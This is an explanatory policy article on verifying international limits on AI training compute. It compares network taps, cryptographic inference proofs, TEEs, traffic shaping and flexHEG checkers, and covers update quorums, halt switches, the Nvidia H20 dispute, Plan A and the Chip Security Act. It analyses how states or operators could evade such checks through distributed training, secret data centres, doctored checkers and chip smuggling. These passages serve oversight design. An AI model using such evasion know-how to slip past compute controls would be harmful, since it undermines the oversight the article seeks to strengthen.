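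Song reports no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. That is encouraging, but if errors are independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6 in a million blocks. Each answer takes 315 blocks, so as many as one honest answer in 2,000 could fail, compared with Song's target of one in a million. The system is also much less advanced than FlashProve. Its main test used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time. A test on a 30-billion-weight model covered only part of the procedure and left the weights public.

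### What a proof leaves open

Someone checking a claim with a FlashProve proof doesn't have to trust Nvidia, the data centre or the provider, but does have to trust the cryptography and the checking software. Anthropic's team proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

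The verifier also needs to know which model the commitment represents. If the provider supplies the commitment, a proof shows only that the same weights produced each answer. To support a safety rule, the organisation that tests the model should record the commitment when it runs the test. A regulator could then require proofs that a company serves only approved models. Enter.co's *FlashProve* also describes this use.

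FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. The prototype works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles only 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. The start-up Attestable claims a window of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code.

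Longer windows and faster provers would not help with undeclared work. Song points out that a proof shows that someone has a valid record of a computation, whichever GPU performed it. It can therefore establish a minimum amount of work, but the example pledge sets a maximum. The site's owner could prove every answer it sold and still train a forbidden model on the remaining accelerators. FAR.AI's report mentions research on proving how much computation went into training a model. That could verify the history of a model the owner presents, but the owner wouldn't present the forbidden one.

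Proofs could still replace part of a tap system. If a tap records every answer leaving the site, the owner could prove that a random sample of them was computed as claimed, and no secure facility would need to hold the weights. Cankaya expects proofs to replace recomputation if they become practical. The parties would still need to trust the taps.

### Software in existing TEEs

Lucid Computing, a start-up, builds verification software for the TEEs in chips already on sale. The great advantage of such software is speed, because an operator with suitable accelerators can install it without waiting for a new card, enclosure or factory. AI companies also have their own reasons to use TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, presents them as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

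The software has the same weaknesses as the TEEs it runs on, including the need to trust the chip maker, so it suits cloud customers and domestic regulators better than it suits rival states. Song adds that methods built on GPU TEEs do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Lucid Computing's own plan for deterring frontier training, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, starts by limiting network bandwidth. The operator divides its accelerators into pods of limited size, and devices called traffic shapers restrict how fast each pod can exchange data with the outside. Text inference needs little bandwidth compared with a large training run across pods. Suppose pods training a trillion-weight model must exchange two terabytes of corrections after each step. At one gigabyte a second, each exchange takes 33 minutes, so 100,000 steps take more than six years.

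Developers can reduce that delay by exchanging corrections less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the exchanges would take only 23 days, although the model might learn less well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could weaken verification. Lucid therefore claims only that its design would make it uneconomic to train a new model at least ten times the size of today's largest. It describes traffic shaping as a first phase, to be followed by taps with recomputation. The shapers also have to work as claimed, so rivals would need to inspect them like any other checker on the data path.

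### Comparing the methods

The best method depends on the claim being checked. A mathematical proof could eventually confirm which model produced an answer without a hardware checker. To verify a cap on training, the verifier has to know that no forbidden run took place, so a trustworthy device must watch the hardware or its connections. A tap between racks could do much of what a device attached to an accelerator would do, but rivals would still have to be able to inspect it or bring their own.

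| Method | Cost | Trust required | Secrecy | Coverage | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for taps on outside links; much more for internal links | Taps, hashing devices, rerun machines and guards | The secure facility handles weights and prompts | All traffic on tapped links; not work that stays behind them | Amodo has tested hashing on single links; the full system is a design |
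| Cryptographic proof | 70–95 times the GPU time of prompt processing, for each answer proved | Cryptography, checking software and the source of the model's commitment | Hides weights but not architecture; timing may leak information | Only the answers proved | Research prototype, limited to 1,024 tokens |
| Software in existing TEEs | 1–7.5% of output in Nvidia's tests | The chip maker, and an operator who won't attack the hardware | Hides the workload from the operator if the TEE holds | Only work inside the TEE | Available on recent chips |
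| Attached checker | Petrie and Aarne's guess at an acceptable increase is 1–2% of hardware cost in typical cases | The checker, its link, its enclosure and whoever controls updates | Data stays in the enclosure, but the checker may read it | All traffic through the interlock, declared or not; samples of the arithmetic | 2–4 years before the first retrofits, if integration is easy |

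## Deciding who may change the rules and what the checker may do

Whoever signs a checker's firmware updates can replace the version that everyone inspected with one that serves only one side. Banning updates would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing bugs or adapting rules to new training methods. FlexHEG allows updates but divides the authority to approve them among several parties, called the update quorum.

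### How a checker accepts an update

In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne set out, each device stores the public keys of the authorised parties and the number of signatures it needs, k. When someone offers it new firmware, the device does the following:

1. It computes the firmware's hash.
2. It ignores signatures from anyone who is not on its list.
3. It counts each party once, even if that party has signed several times.
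4. It checks the remaining signatures against the stored keys.
5. It accepts the firmware if at least k signatures are valid.

Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for moving a setting within a fixed range. Updates that change the list of signers should have the highest threshold, because otherwise two of three parties could remove the third with an ordinary two-signature update.

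An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it. This does little harm if the checker only reports, because each report identifies the rules the checker used. If the checker has to enforce the rules, old firmware must stop working at some point. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each version an expiry date, perhaps a month away at first and later three months. The device locks if the owner has installed nothing newer by then. Alternatively, the owner could periodically load a licence that names the oldest version still allowed. The owner can bring in updates and licences by any route, so the checker doesn't need an internet connection.

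### Two rival states and a neutral body

Suppose State A, State B and a neutral body each hold one signing key.

| Signatures needed | Who can block a change | Who can impose a change | Whose chips could stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one party | Nobody alone or in a pair | Everyone's, if one party refuses to renew expiring firmware |
| Any two | Any two parties acting together | Any two parties | Those of a state that the other two parties target |
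| Any one, for emergency repairs | Nobody | Any one party | Anyone's, if a party passes off a harmful update as a repair |

Requiring all three signatures gives each state the best protection against rules aimed at it. But if State A discovers a flaw that lets it bypass its own checkers, it can refuse to sign the repair and keep evading the rules while State B's chips remain bound by them. The neutral body can also veto any change, even one that both states want.

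If any two signatures are enough, State B and the neutral body can repair the flaw without State A, but they could also slow down a type of accelerator that only State A uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. When a change needs k of n votes, a party can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. Here n − k is one, so a state with one vote can't block a change alone. The neutral body has the deciding vote whenever the two states disagree, which gives both of them a reason to bribe or threaten it.

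Allowing emergency repairs with one signature is the fastest option and by far the most dangerous, because a device can't distinguish a repair from a back door. A single signature is safe only for changes whose effects the device can limit by itself, such as adjusting a setting within a narrow range.

The threshold also affects the risks from stolen and lost keys. Suppose each of the three keys has an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen each year. After ten years, the chance that thieves have enough keys to sign an update is about 45 per cent if one signature is enough, 9 per cent if two are needed and 0.6 per cent if all three are. If the 2 per cent is instead the chance of losing a key, the chance that nobody can sign a valid update after ten years is about 0.6 per cent with a threshold of one and 45 per cent with a threshold of three.

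Renewing existing firmware can require fewer signatures than changing it, because a renewal adds no new code. If one signature is enough to renew, no party can threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But State A could then agree to stricter firmware while secretly renewing the old version for some of its own data centres. Inspectors could have every chip attest to its firmware version, but State A might claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs. If the other parties have seen State A's signatures 41 and 43, they can demand to see number 42.

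For these two states, a sensible arrangement would require all three signatures for new firmware and any two for renewals, with every signature numbered. State A could still block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting. Any threshold that let the other parties overrule a state on a repair would also let them change the rules without its consent. If a repair were blocked, the states would have to fall back on inspections or leave the agreement.

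### The powers to report, refuse and disable

How much harm a bad update can do depends on which powers the hardware gives the checker.

If the checker can only report, it signs records that the owner can show to others. These records give the other state evidence of past conduct, and an owner who stops providing them attracts suspicion. The main new risk is that the records reveal secrets. The owner can also leave the agreement at any time and keep all its computing power.

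A checker that can refuse workloads could, for example, stop a training run when it reaches the cap. A state can then make a promise that it cannot drop on its own, because changing the rule requires other parties' signatures. To escape the rule, the state would have to break into its own devices or build new chips, and either would give its rival some time to respond. The power to refuse also creates new risks, including mistaken refusals that could interrupt lawful work and a flaw that frees only one side's chips from the rule.

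Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two powers. In it, the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. W is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance of winning for the state that breaks the agreement first. That state gains by breaking the agreement only if W × (1 − c) × p is greater than 1.

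With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, cheating is worth more than the agreement only if p, the cheating state's chance of winning, exceeds 74 per cent. If checkers only report, a state that detects cheating can respond at once, which keeps p near 50 per cent and the expected value of cheating at about 0.68. If checkers also refuse workloads, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips might have an 80 per cent chance of winning, which would make cheating worth 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on reporting are probably more stable, provided that reporting is enough to address the risks.

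That conclusion depends on the values chosen. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile once p exceeds 56 per cent, and even a reporting agreement might not prevent that. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to extinction, so giving both a value of 0 makes agreements look more stable than they are. The power to refuse is most useful when a short burst of forbidden work could do lasting damage before anyone responds.

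The power to disable goes further, because it can stop a chip that is following every rule. This helps when chips go missing. If a state says that 5,000 accelerators sank with a cargo ship, the other parties can refuse to license them, so it matters much less whether the claim is true. But anyone who can withhold licences can also use that power to threaten a foreign rival or a domestic critic.

If a licence needs k of n signatures, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chip. Any one of three parties can therefore stop it when all three must sign. If one signature is enough, the chip stops only if all three refuse, and Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement like this to prevent abuse. They also describe a region lock, in which a chip works only if it is close enough to an authorised server. The server's owner could shut down a whole area but could not single out one customer.

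A licence also has to expire soon enough to prevent a breach. An owner near the end of a lawful run could pass the cap within days, so refusing to renew a three-month licence would probably take effect too late. Refusing to renew a three-day licence might work in time, but with licences that short, any interruption in their supply would quickly stop lawful work. For a pledge about training runs, it is safer to have the checker block work beyond the cap and to use licences mainly for chips that inspectors cannot find.

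### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025, China's government accused Nvidia of selling chips that already had some of these powers. The chips were H20s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* recounts that a few months before the accusation, a US lawmaker proposed compulsory location checks and start-up restrictions for AI chips to stop people smuggling Nvidia's GPUs into China. The proposal combined a power to report (location checks) with a power to refuse or disable (start-up restrictions).

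At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues". According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It based this claim on the experts' statements rather than a published test of the H20.

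Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied a few days later. He had previously worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published his statement in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he also used it to urge American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking and disabling chips.

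In Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and a permanent flaw that users could not remove. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He instead recommended optional software for monitoring and repairs that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

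Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let the government obtain the keys. The government planned to divide each key between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. But both agencies belonged to the US government, so this offered a foreign customer little protection. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that gave the government access and still use the encryption. The Clipper chip therefore supports two of the concerns about checkers, that a quorum is only useful if its members are independent and that a flaw can help the people the device was meant to control.

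Reber's argument is strong against secret controls and controls held by one company or government, but weaker against a checker that the owner knows about and whose updates need several parties' approval. His alternative, optional software, can't verify a pledge between rivals because an owner who wants to cheat can turn it off.

The dispute suggests that a checker from one side will struggle to win the other side's trust even if it works exactly as claimed. Nvidia could deny that the H20 had a back door, but outsiders could not confirm this because the chip's design is closed. Even if the denial was true in August 2025, it could not cover later firmware. Only Nvidia can sign that firmware, and a future US law might require Nvidia to change it. American proposals for such controls were enough to make the suspicion plausible.

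An open, jointly controlled checker might not have satisfied Beijing, because the Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and may have had commercial reasons for the accusation. The number of American chips in China may grow. Fudan University cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that the US government had approved purchases of Nvidia's more powerful H200 by about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 chips each. If all ten bought their full allowance, they would have about 750,000 more chips that depend on Nvidia's signature.

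### Surveillance, power, sabotage and coercion

Suspicion in Beijing was partly about surveillance. FlexHEG's designers reply that the checker can examine a workload locally and release only a yes or a no. Aarne and Petrie add that the owner would always know what the checker was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. This works well for a fixed question, such as whether a run stayed below the cap, but not if an authority can keep inventing new questions, because 256 yes-or-no answers could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The quorum therefore has to approve the questions as well as the code, and the checker needs a limit on its total output. Licences can enter through a data diode, which carries data in only one direction, so nothing leaves by the same route.

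An open design helps outsiders find surveillance functions and flaws, but it can't stop a quorum from agreeing on an oppressive rule. Aarne and Petrie would put the power to enforce rules only on specialised AI chips, not on phones or personal computers. They also suggest a baseline ruleset that, like a bill of rights, no later update could override. It would always allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and perhaps the use of models that the parties had once approved as safe. But the baseline would be hard to build, and the parties could not fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

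Another safeguard is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. The parties might start with strict rules after a serious accident and then add exceptions. Owners would not have to fear harsher rules later, but the parties could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments worried enough to adopt such a system would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and more multilateral. This is a reasonable defence during an emergency, but it is less reassuring to people who worry that governments will keep the controls afterwards.

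Sabotage is harder to prevent, because an attacker could exploit any mechanism that can stop accelerators. The quorum makes it harder to forge an order, but expiry dates let an attacker cause harm just by delaying renewals. Owners can reduce this risk by renewing early. If licences last 90 days and the owner installs a new one every 30 days, an attacker has to block renewals for at least 60 days before any chip stops.

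Governments might also coerce the people who hold the keys. Expiry dates limit how long a coerced approval lasts, and numbered signatures make secret signatures easier to discover. Giving a state several votes, each with its own representative, would add little protection, because Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote together. The neutral body could divide its key among offices in several countries, so that no single government could seize enough pieces to sign. But none of these measures helps much against a government that forces a signatory not to sign. Expiry dates make such refusals more powerful, which is another reason to require fewer signatures to renew old firmware than to approve new firmware.

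### Plan A's halt switches

These questions came up in July 2026 in an argument over Plan A, a proposed agreement under which either the United States or China could halt the other's AI chips. In *AI 2040*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, present the plan as a year-by-year scenario that reaches superintelligence in 2040, after a delay of about ten years. They describe the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

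Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text but is not a listed author, summarises the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If there are 20.2 million frontier chips, the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, about 300,000 would still be missing, three times as many as at the example site.

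The halt switches are meant to stop a sudden race if the agreement collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the countries would keep building up computing power during the agreement, and could use all of it to speed up AI development once the agreement ended. The plan's answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM, an earlier proposal in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

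Each state could disable the other's chips with a single refusal. This makes the threat credible, because a state that detects cheating needs nobody's permission to act. But one mistaken or malicious decision could also halt the chips. If each government had a 1 per cent chance each year of halting the chips for a reason unrelated to cheating, the chance of at least one such halt in ten years would be about 18 per cent. Requiring a neutral body to agree would reduce that risk, but a cheating state could then escape the penalty by winning over that body alone.

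Alexander defends the regulations in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to US controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections without turning the country into a police state. The rules would not cover laptops or phones, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the laptops or phones in the world. The comparison is convincing for registration and inspections but not for the halt switches, since no foreign government can shut down an American drug factory.

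The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that surveillance would be much worse than Alexander suggests, because governments could read what passes through AI systems on which the whole economy depends. Plan A reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests. But according to the critique, the caps are 100,000 H100-equivalents with a full guarantee that no records are kept, 100 million with a partial guarantee and 100 billion with none, so at those limits about 99.9 per cent of the capacity would be unprotected. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that the likely alternatives would be worse for privacy.

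The critique's other main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before somebody uses the switch. In the scenario, the two countries' regulators disagree about a new training method, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. A government might also halt the chips to gain an economic advantage if its own economy depended on them less. Nuclear deterrence at least has a fairly clear trigger, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that monitoring can show that a state has broken the agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in it.

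The plan's author answered that the group had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better structure. He argued that even without one, research transparency and the threat of a halt would improve on an unregulated race. That may be true, but two governments would want a way to respond to a disputed training run without stopping the rest of each other's AI industry. Checkers that could refuse a particular workload would give them a smaller step to take first. The states could agree that a disputed run must pause for 30 days while inspectors examine it, and use the halt switch only against a state that expels the inspectors or disables its checkers.

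## Putting checkers into an export rule or a treaty

A checker produces signed records, but a rule also needs a count of the chips that the rule covers and an agreed response when a record is missing or wrong. The United States is close to requiring a much simpler check of where exported AI chips are. No treaty yet requires a check on how anyone uses them.

### One month at the example site

Suppose two states have agreed that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations. The site with 100,000 accelerators has open network cards in sealed racks. Its owner uses 30,000 accelerators for a new training run. The other 70,000 do inference in 97 groups of about ten racks, and the checkers stop these groups from exchanging data with one another. Deployment would then take six steps:

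1. **Count the chips.** The parties register every accelerator and every checker's public key, starting at the factory for new chips. Inspectors count the site's 1,389 racks and compare them with the register. This has to come first, because clean records from every checker mean little if nobody knows how many chips have no checker.
2. **Fit the checkers.** Inspectors watch the installation and seal the racks.
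3. **Inspect a sample.** Inspectors take some checkers apart before installation. They also sample the replacement parts, about 290 a month if one hardware failure in five needs a new part, because a cheat could otherwise swap in doctored checkers gradually. They can examine every seal once a month by visiting 46 racks a day.
4. **Collect signed verdicts.** Each checker signs a daily statement with its operation count, its group, its firmware version and any alarm. That makes three million statements a month.
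5. **Investigate anomalies.** Hardware faults would silence about 48 checkers a day. If repairs take three days, about 144 should be silent at any time, so the owner would have to explain a total of 1,000.
6. **Respond.** The parties apply penalties that they agreed in advance.

At the end of the month, the verifier has the register, the signed statements, the inspectors' notes and a list of faults with their explanations. The training run could have used at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations, even if all 30,000 accelerators ran the whole month at their top speed of 10^15 operations a second each. No inference group could have done more than about 1.9 × 10^24. If the checkers and seals worked, the verifier knows that no run begun on these chips that month passed the cap, without having seen any weights, code or data.

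The owner keeps the workload logs, the training data and the saved versions of the model. It also has copies of the signed statements, which it can use to answer a false accusation. It may need the logs soon, because after a second month the count based on top speed would reach 1.56 × 10^26, and the owner would have to justify a lower figure with verified samples. If the other state has a similar site, each government holds the same kind of evidence about its rival.

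Some alarms will be false. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on clouds whose operators cooperated. If a classifier wrongly flagged one inference group in 20, it would flag about five of the 97 groups each time it ran. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when an operator is trying to fool them.

A refusal to cooperate is easier to prove than an illegal training run. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. If 1,000 checkers sent no reports and the owner kept inspectors away from them, the verifier could respond without proving how the accelerators had been used. It might first demand more inspections. If that failed, chip sales could stop, or the other state could be allowed to exceed the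 cap too.

### Chips without checkers

None of this evidence covers chips missing from the register, and there may be many. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If one owner had them all and they ran as fast as the accelerators at the example site, they could reach the cap in less than a week. They are probably scattered among many owners, but even a tenth of them could reach it in about two months.

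Older chips with known owners are less of a problem, since inspectors can at least find them and arrange a retrofit.

Secret data centres are harder to detect. One with 10,000 accelerators would need about 290 days to reach the cap. At 1,200 watts each, its chips would draw 12 megawatts, compared with 120 megawatts for a site ten times as large. The smaller site would be much easier to pass off as an ordinary factory. Ansari reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

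An export rule or treaty also has little effect on chipmakers it doesn't cover. A US export rule can't require checkers in chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese customers. A treaty could, if China joined and let inspectors count the chips leaving its factories. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, so counting at the factory is feasible for now. Counting will get harder as more countries build such factories.

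Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It predicts that people will get round any single point of control. That is a good reason to collect several kinds of evidence, so that if someone avoids the checkers, other evidence could still reveal the cheating.

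### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three that use devices and three that rely on people. They put flexHEG in the same layer as network taps, so fitting a separate checker to every rack would complete only one of the six.

| Layer | What it could add to the month's evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records made inside each accelerator | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
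| Network taps, including flexHEG | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Signs of more work than the owner declared | Probably needs separate trusted machines to test the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of a secret site or an order to bypass the checkers | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
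| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Evidence of hidden sites, perhaps without the other state's help | Third parties find it hard to verify |

They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance without the others. But the search for secret sites depends mainly on the chip register and the layers that rely on people. If 200 people know what a secret site is for, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 87 per cent. With 50 people it is about 39 per cent. The real figures could be much lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and punish informers.

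The layers also become less independent if the agreement starts to collapse, because a state that expels the inspectors can cut off the taps, the sensors and the interviews on the same day. Intelligence agencies could still gather evidence, and a few whistleblowers might too.

An agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the device-based layers until research progresses substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need no complex new technology.

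### How much each side has to reveal

Monitoring that provides more evidence usually also exposes more about the inspected state, a long-standing problem for arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without threatening the inspected state's security, and that often no level of monitoring does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

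*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) explains why this is worse for some technologies than for others. When a military use looks like a civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. When a technology is part of many other activities, a close look also reveals more about those activities. AI computing has both problems, because the same accelerators can train a commercial or a military model, and a single data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

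A checker makes it easier to tell a large training run from other work without showing anyone the model. It does less to protect the other information that the agreement reveals. A rival could learn from the register where the accelerators are, which would help it plan an attack on them. The daily statements would show how many accelerators work together, and a sudden change might reveal a military emergency.

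The parties could limit the exposure by exempting small sites. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An intelligence agency could keep its most secret work on 1,000 unmonitored accelerators, which would need about eight years to reach the cap by themselves. But several exempt sites could pool their work, or one could finish a run that had already used 9 × 10^25 operations elsewhere. The parties would therefore need to limit the total number of exempt accelerators and restrict the transfer of partly trained models to exempt sites.

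### Starting with exports or with a treaty

The United States can adopt an export rule without any foreign government's agreement. It already decides whether companies may ship advanced AI chips to many countries, so it can require a check as a condition of sale. Its regulators can generally rely on Nvidia's keys and firmware, so the first checks don't need a new processor. But an export rule gives assurance only to the American side, because it gives China no evidence about the chips that American companies use at home.

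A treaty would have to give both sides evidence, and each would have to accept the equipment that produces it. An export rule and a treaty would share some groundwork, such as a chip register and trained inspectors. But if the checker first appeared as an American condition of sale, with an American company holding the keys, China would probably be as suspicious of it as it is of Nvidia's H20. If the United States hoped that an export rule might lead to a treaty, it would do better to publish the checker's design and share control of its updates from the beginning.

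Buyers might accept more checks if they could get more chips in return. Baker and colleagues point out that US controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If exporters could verify how customers used the chips, the US government could relax some of those controls without giving up their purpose, and American companies could sell more chips.

### The Chip Security Act

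Congress is close to taking the export route. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* with Bill Foster and six other members on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help establish whether anyone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. It could include inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, so it wouldn't have to be a device, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

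Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sensible, and Commerce could address it by requiring unannounced visits.

Staffing may be a bigger limitation. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. They would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and their tasks would include writing regulations and processing licences. Ten people could not also inspect data centres around the world, so the bureau would have to rely mostly on automatic checks or on the companies' own reports.

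The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would be in a package of Senate amendments, along with two others aimed at China's chip supply. The House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them.

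By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the final defence package with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. But its chances looked good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half-century.

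The industry has also become less resistant. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By early December, Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits. During the H20 dispute a year earlier, its chief security officer had recommended monitoring software that customers could refuse.

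### What a location check can establish

The most promising automatic method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip and receives the chip's signed reply within four milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is. It can seem nearer only if somebody takes the signing key out of the chip and puts it in a machine closer to the server, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key.

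Ansari cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100's existing security features might be enough to support it, so a software update could enable it on some chips already in use, though smugglers would have no reason to install the update.

In October 2026, CSET compared timed signals with four kinds of inspection or inventory check and with other ways of locating chips, such as satellite positioning. Tavenner reports that only timed signals and physical inspections met all of CSET's criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

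Feldgoise says timed signals have serious limitations. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. If a chip stops answering, the regulator knows something is wrong, but the chip may have been smuggled or may have broken down.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is good, though the article's conclusion that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale looks too pessimistic given CSET's more detailed work.

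US rules already depend on who uses the chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a Commerce Department licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Kasanmascheff adds that an operator can need a licence even for chips it already has, if it starts using them for such a company in China. Commerce can ask the operator for its customer records, but a customer may hide its identity by using an intermediary. Evidence from the hardware would have to show which job each chip was working on, which would require something much closer to a workload checker.

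### How ready the parts are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Applied to the deployment sequence, the main ratings are:

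| Step | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Analysis of trade data | Currently deployable |
| Count the chips | Chip registry | Near-term |
| Count the chips | Timed location checks in software | Near-term |
| Fit the checkers | FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
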